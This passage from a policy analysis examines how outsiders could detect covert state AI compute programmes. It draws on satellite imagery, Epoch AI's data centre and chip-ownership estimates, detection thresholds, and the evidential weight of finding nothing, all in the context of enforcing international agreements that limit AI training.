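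In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation thinks images are better for following construction than for finding a data centre, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings. The Federation's author had contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, so the Colossus case is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

### Epoch AI's catalogue

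Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version of the catalogue, which covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at the listed sites and the world total.

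Most of the other half of the world's compute is not secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says it misses many below 100 megawatts. The 46% therefore doesn't measure the chance that Epoch AI would find a hidden site, which could be much lower. Its analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and a covert programme would try to avoid all three. They found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, by reading about them in the *New York Times*, searching images of the county for cleared land, and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. But they have also found sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio and noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

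Once they have found a building, they can estimate its compute from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works:

1. The analysts count the cooling units and measure the fans. The Omaha building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
2. A formula based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, in this case 210.5 megawatts.
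3. The analysts subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the power available to the computers.
4. They infer the type of chip from the building's owner and opening date, then divide the power by what one chip and its share of the other equipment would need.

A permit for the same building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers assume three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a ton removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit implies 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396, or about 212 megawatts, within 1% of the estimate from the image. The method isn't usually this accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It makes larger errors when it misidentifies the equipment. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling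 towers.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. In May they saw parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and they changed the building's status to operational. By August the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger was never secret, since construction began with an official ceremony, but anyone who had images of an unannounced site and knew what to look for could see the same signs.

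### How small a site can outsiders find?

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, which would work only if countries could detect violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight such proposals. They divide enforcement into preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden sites that already have chips. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites is the first of these tasks to become impractical.

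The table gives their assessment of sites of different sizes. It assumes about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | If nobody is hiding the site | If somebody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large | Mostly detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large for the building | Mostly detectable | Outsiders could miss it |
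| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Satellites cannot distinguish it | Harder still |

Power records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres worldwide in 2023 at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could check the sites above 10 megawatts one by one, but a 0.1-megawatt site would be hard to pick out from the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity. A foreign government can photograph a site from orbit without permission, but it needs the local utility's cooperation to see the power records, and a state running a covert programme is unlikely to allow that.

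The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one small study of satellite images. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that tries to tell data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Those four used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four sites are also too few to estimate how often the classifier misses small data centres. If it recognised 30% of them, it would still miss all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

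Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single study and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the threshold may also be too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists limited its own study to sites of at least 50–100 megawatts and still doubted that images alone could find them. The two views may differ because they describe different tasks. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is much easier than searching a whole country for one. A search also produces false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, investigators would have to check 10,000 buildings that weren't data centres.

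How much a site below the threshold matters depends on what its owner could train there. Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, the total would be

10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than 200 times the estimate for GPT-3 and nearly seven times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the same speed, a site with only 100 H100s could reach the lowest limit in about five months, while 10,000 H100s would need about four years to reach the highest. Enforcing the lowest limit would therefore depend on finding sites that cannot be distinguished from ordinary buildings in satellite images.

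### Counting the chips

Another approach is to estimate how many AI chips companies have made and then work out who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates production from chipmakers' revenue, average prices, company statements and outside analysts' figures, then uses similar sources to assign the chips to owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten use these estimates to set a rough upper limit on hidden compute:

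1. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million "chips". Epoch AI's figures suggest that the unit is really H100-equivalents, and that the total covers sales up to the end of 2025.
2. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to a named company, leaving about 4.5 million.
3. Of these, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch AI treats as one group. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.
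4. Researchers could probably trace much of the 4.5 million with more work. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

The last step is a judgement, not a calculation of how many of the 4.5 million could be traced by other researchers. The total is also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Some errors cancel out in the total, but a 5% error in the 20.2 million would be as large as the missing million.

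Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2026, or 26%, according to its *Largest AI Data Center*. It had traced about 10 million others to a company but could not say which building they were in. Koopmanschap and Barten put the located share at 15%, but they seem to have combined the share from November 2025 with a later total.

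The upper limit of a million depends on the assumption that companies such as Google and Microsoft are not lending their chips to a covert government project. If they were, the project could use chips that Epoch AI had already traced.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but this figure excludes chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into the country in 2024. The world total still includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it first sold them, but they are attributed to other owners. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling involves the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the largest American companies.

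The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in 2026 that a competent covert programme in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. That would be about 100,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the missing million. The missing million includes chips anywhere in the world whose owners are hard to identify. Most of these owners probably have nothing to hide, and no single government could easily collect all the chips. The diverted chips would not all have to come from the missing million, because a covert programme could also take them from known Chinese companies. 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 9% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to those companies.

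### What 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would amount to

Suppose a state hid 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times the AI Futures Project's estimate but half of the missing million. The table compares this stock with known sites and companies. The site figures come from Epoch AI, whose estimate for Colossus 2 had risen from about 1.1 million to 1.475 million by the end of November 2026. The company figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

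| Compared with | H100-equivalents | The hidden stock as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest site, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 34% |
| Stargate Abilene, the second largest, November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 49% |
| Everything OpenAI used, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 29% |
| Everything SpaceXAI used, December 2025 | 615,000 | 81% |
| The world, end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 2.5% |
| The world, end of 2026 (rough estimate) | 50 million | 1% |

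The last row follows from two of Epoch AI's growth rates. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. The amount they add each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued through 2026, they would add another 34 million, bringing the total to a little above 50 million.

A hidden stock of this size could support a serious AI programme. It is larger than the 386,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2024 and the 300,000 in the largest single data centre in June 2025. Under the same assumptions as before, it could carry out about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, about nine times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3.

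But the hidden stock's share of the world's compute would shrink quickly unless its owner kept adding chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or 500,000 in a little over three weeks. If an agreement stopped chip production, the stock's share would stay the same.

The hidden stock's power use would depend on its chips. Colossus 2's computing equipment uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Horinger's, which has Huawei chips, uses about 2.1. The stock would need roughly 420 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency or more than a gigawatt at Horinger's. A Chinese programme that relied on domestic chips would avoid foreign sellers, but its sites would be easier to find because they would need about two and a half times as much power and cooling for the same compute.

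All of these amounts are far above the 10-megawatt threshold. If the whole stock were at one site, it would be one of the largest data centres in the world, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing it even if they did not know who was using it.

### Why smaller programmes may matter more

The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. If it halves every year, a dangerous capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 12,500 in three years and about 6,000 in four. At today's efficiency, a site with 6,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 10 megawatts. Better chips would provide the same compute with less power and cooling, leaving less for satellites to detect.

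The leading companies benefit from the same progress, so a small covert programme would not necessarily catch up with them. The gap in capability matters if the danger is that one state gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. It matters much less if any group could do great harm with a model above some fixed level of capability, even when other groups have better models.

If an agreement made the leaders stop, a covert programme could close that gap. One author at the AI Futures Project puts the risk of a covert Chinese programme overtaking the leaders under such an agreement at about 20%. That seems high for a programme with 0.5% of the world's compute, but less so if everyone else has stopped. The estimate is one person's judgement about a situation that has never occurred.

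Leaked methods would also help a small programme. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to earlier work cited by Epoch AI. A group that knew which experiments had succeeded could skip many of the failures, much as Soviet engineers did with the Smyth Report. Keeping methods secret is therefore useful even when everyone knows a company's data centres exist.

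The third possibility is dispersed training, in which many smaller sites train one model despite the delays in exchanging data. Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods that need less communication to make compute limits harder to enforce. With good enough methods, a project could spread 500,000 H100-equivalents over 50 sites of 10,000, each near the threshold.

Dispersal also creates a risk of discovery, because outsiders could find any of the 50 sites and more people would know about them. If each site independently had a 10% chance of discovery, the probability that outsiders would find at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At 2% per site, it would still be 64%. But finding one small site might not reveal the programme, because outsiders could mistake it for an ordinary company's data centre.

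Controls on new chips would be less affected by these changes. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if necessary. If this worked, investigators would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today, but that secret production might become possible as less advanced chips become good enough for dangerous work. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles, which could be much larger.

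### What it means to find nothing

If outsiders search for a covert programme and find nothing, their estimate of the chance that one exists should fall. How far it falls depends on how likely they were to find it. Let p be the probability that a programme exists before the search, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search never produces a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

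p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose the initial probability that a programme exists is 10%. If such a programme had an 80% chance of being detected, finding no sign of it lowers the probability to about 2% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.92). With a 30% chance of detection, the probability falls only to about 7% (0.1 × 0.7 ÷ 0.97). Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against a programme only when detection is likely.

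Nobody knows how likely a search would be to detect a covert AI programme, but the probability should be much higher for one enormous campus than for a group of 10-megawatt sites. A search that finds nothing can therefore make a very large secret site unlikely while barely changing the probability of smaller ones.

Covert programmes also take time to discover. The known covert weapons programmes typically lasted six to eight years before outsiders had strong evidence of them. If outsiders have the same chance of discovering a programme each year, and an even chance of doing so within six years, they have only about a 21% chance within two. An initial 10% probability that a hidden programme exists would then fall to about 8% after two years of finding nothing. AI programmes might be discovered sooner, because data centres are more distinctive than germ-weapons laboratories, but there is no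 confirmed covert AI programme to test this against.

A second search method helps if it can find programmes that the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a 30% chance of success, would together have a 51% chance, and finding nothing would reduce the 10% to about 5%. If both relied on seeing the programme's cooling equipment, the second would add much less.

The formula also helps explain the weakness in Webster's theory about the military complex in Beijing. Being certain that no search could find a programme means setting d to zero, which leaves the probability at 10% after any search. Silence is then not evidence for or against the programme.

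### Hiding what a known site is used for

A government could hide an AI effort by concealing what a data centre is used for, rather than the building itself. Satellite images give little help in identifying that use, because the cooling fans run whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or choosing advertisements. Ownership records don't settle the question either. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the main uses as renting out compute, training the companies' own models and running products such as search and advertising, and says it is unclear which is the largest.

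The uncertainty about how chips are used is larger than the missing million. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its compute between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. A project using 500,000 H100-equivalents would easily fit within that range. By the same estimates, the five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold. The rest had other uses or had not yet been installed.

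A secret project run on a known fleet of chips would still have to displace other work, and the company's engineers might notice. A company that moved its own chips from one model to another would have less to explain than a government that took them from thousands of customers. Companies already keep some internal deployment private without needing a cover story.

Outsiders could learn much more about how a site's chips are used if the owner let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten list measures that include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and data traffic, and repeating part of a training run to check that the owner described it truthfully. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to work, but some of the technology is unfinished, and they do not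 examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Like nuclear safeguards, these inspections would cover only sites that inspectors know about.

Some proposals require rivals to know where data centres are and what they are used for. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The threats would range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state cannot threaten a site it has not found, and if it does not know what a site is used for, it may attack machines that only serve customers or spare those training the model it fears. Satellites help to find sites, but to learn their use a rival would need spies, intercepted communications or the owner's cooperation.
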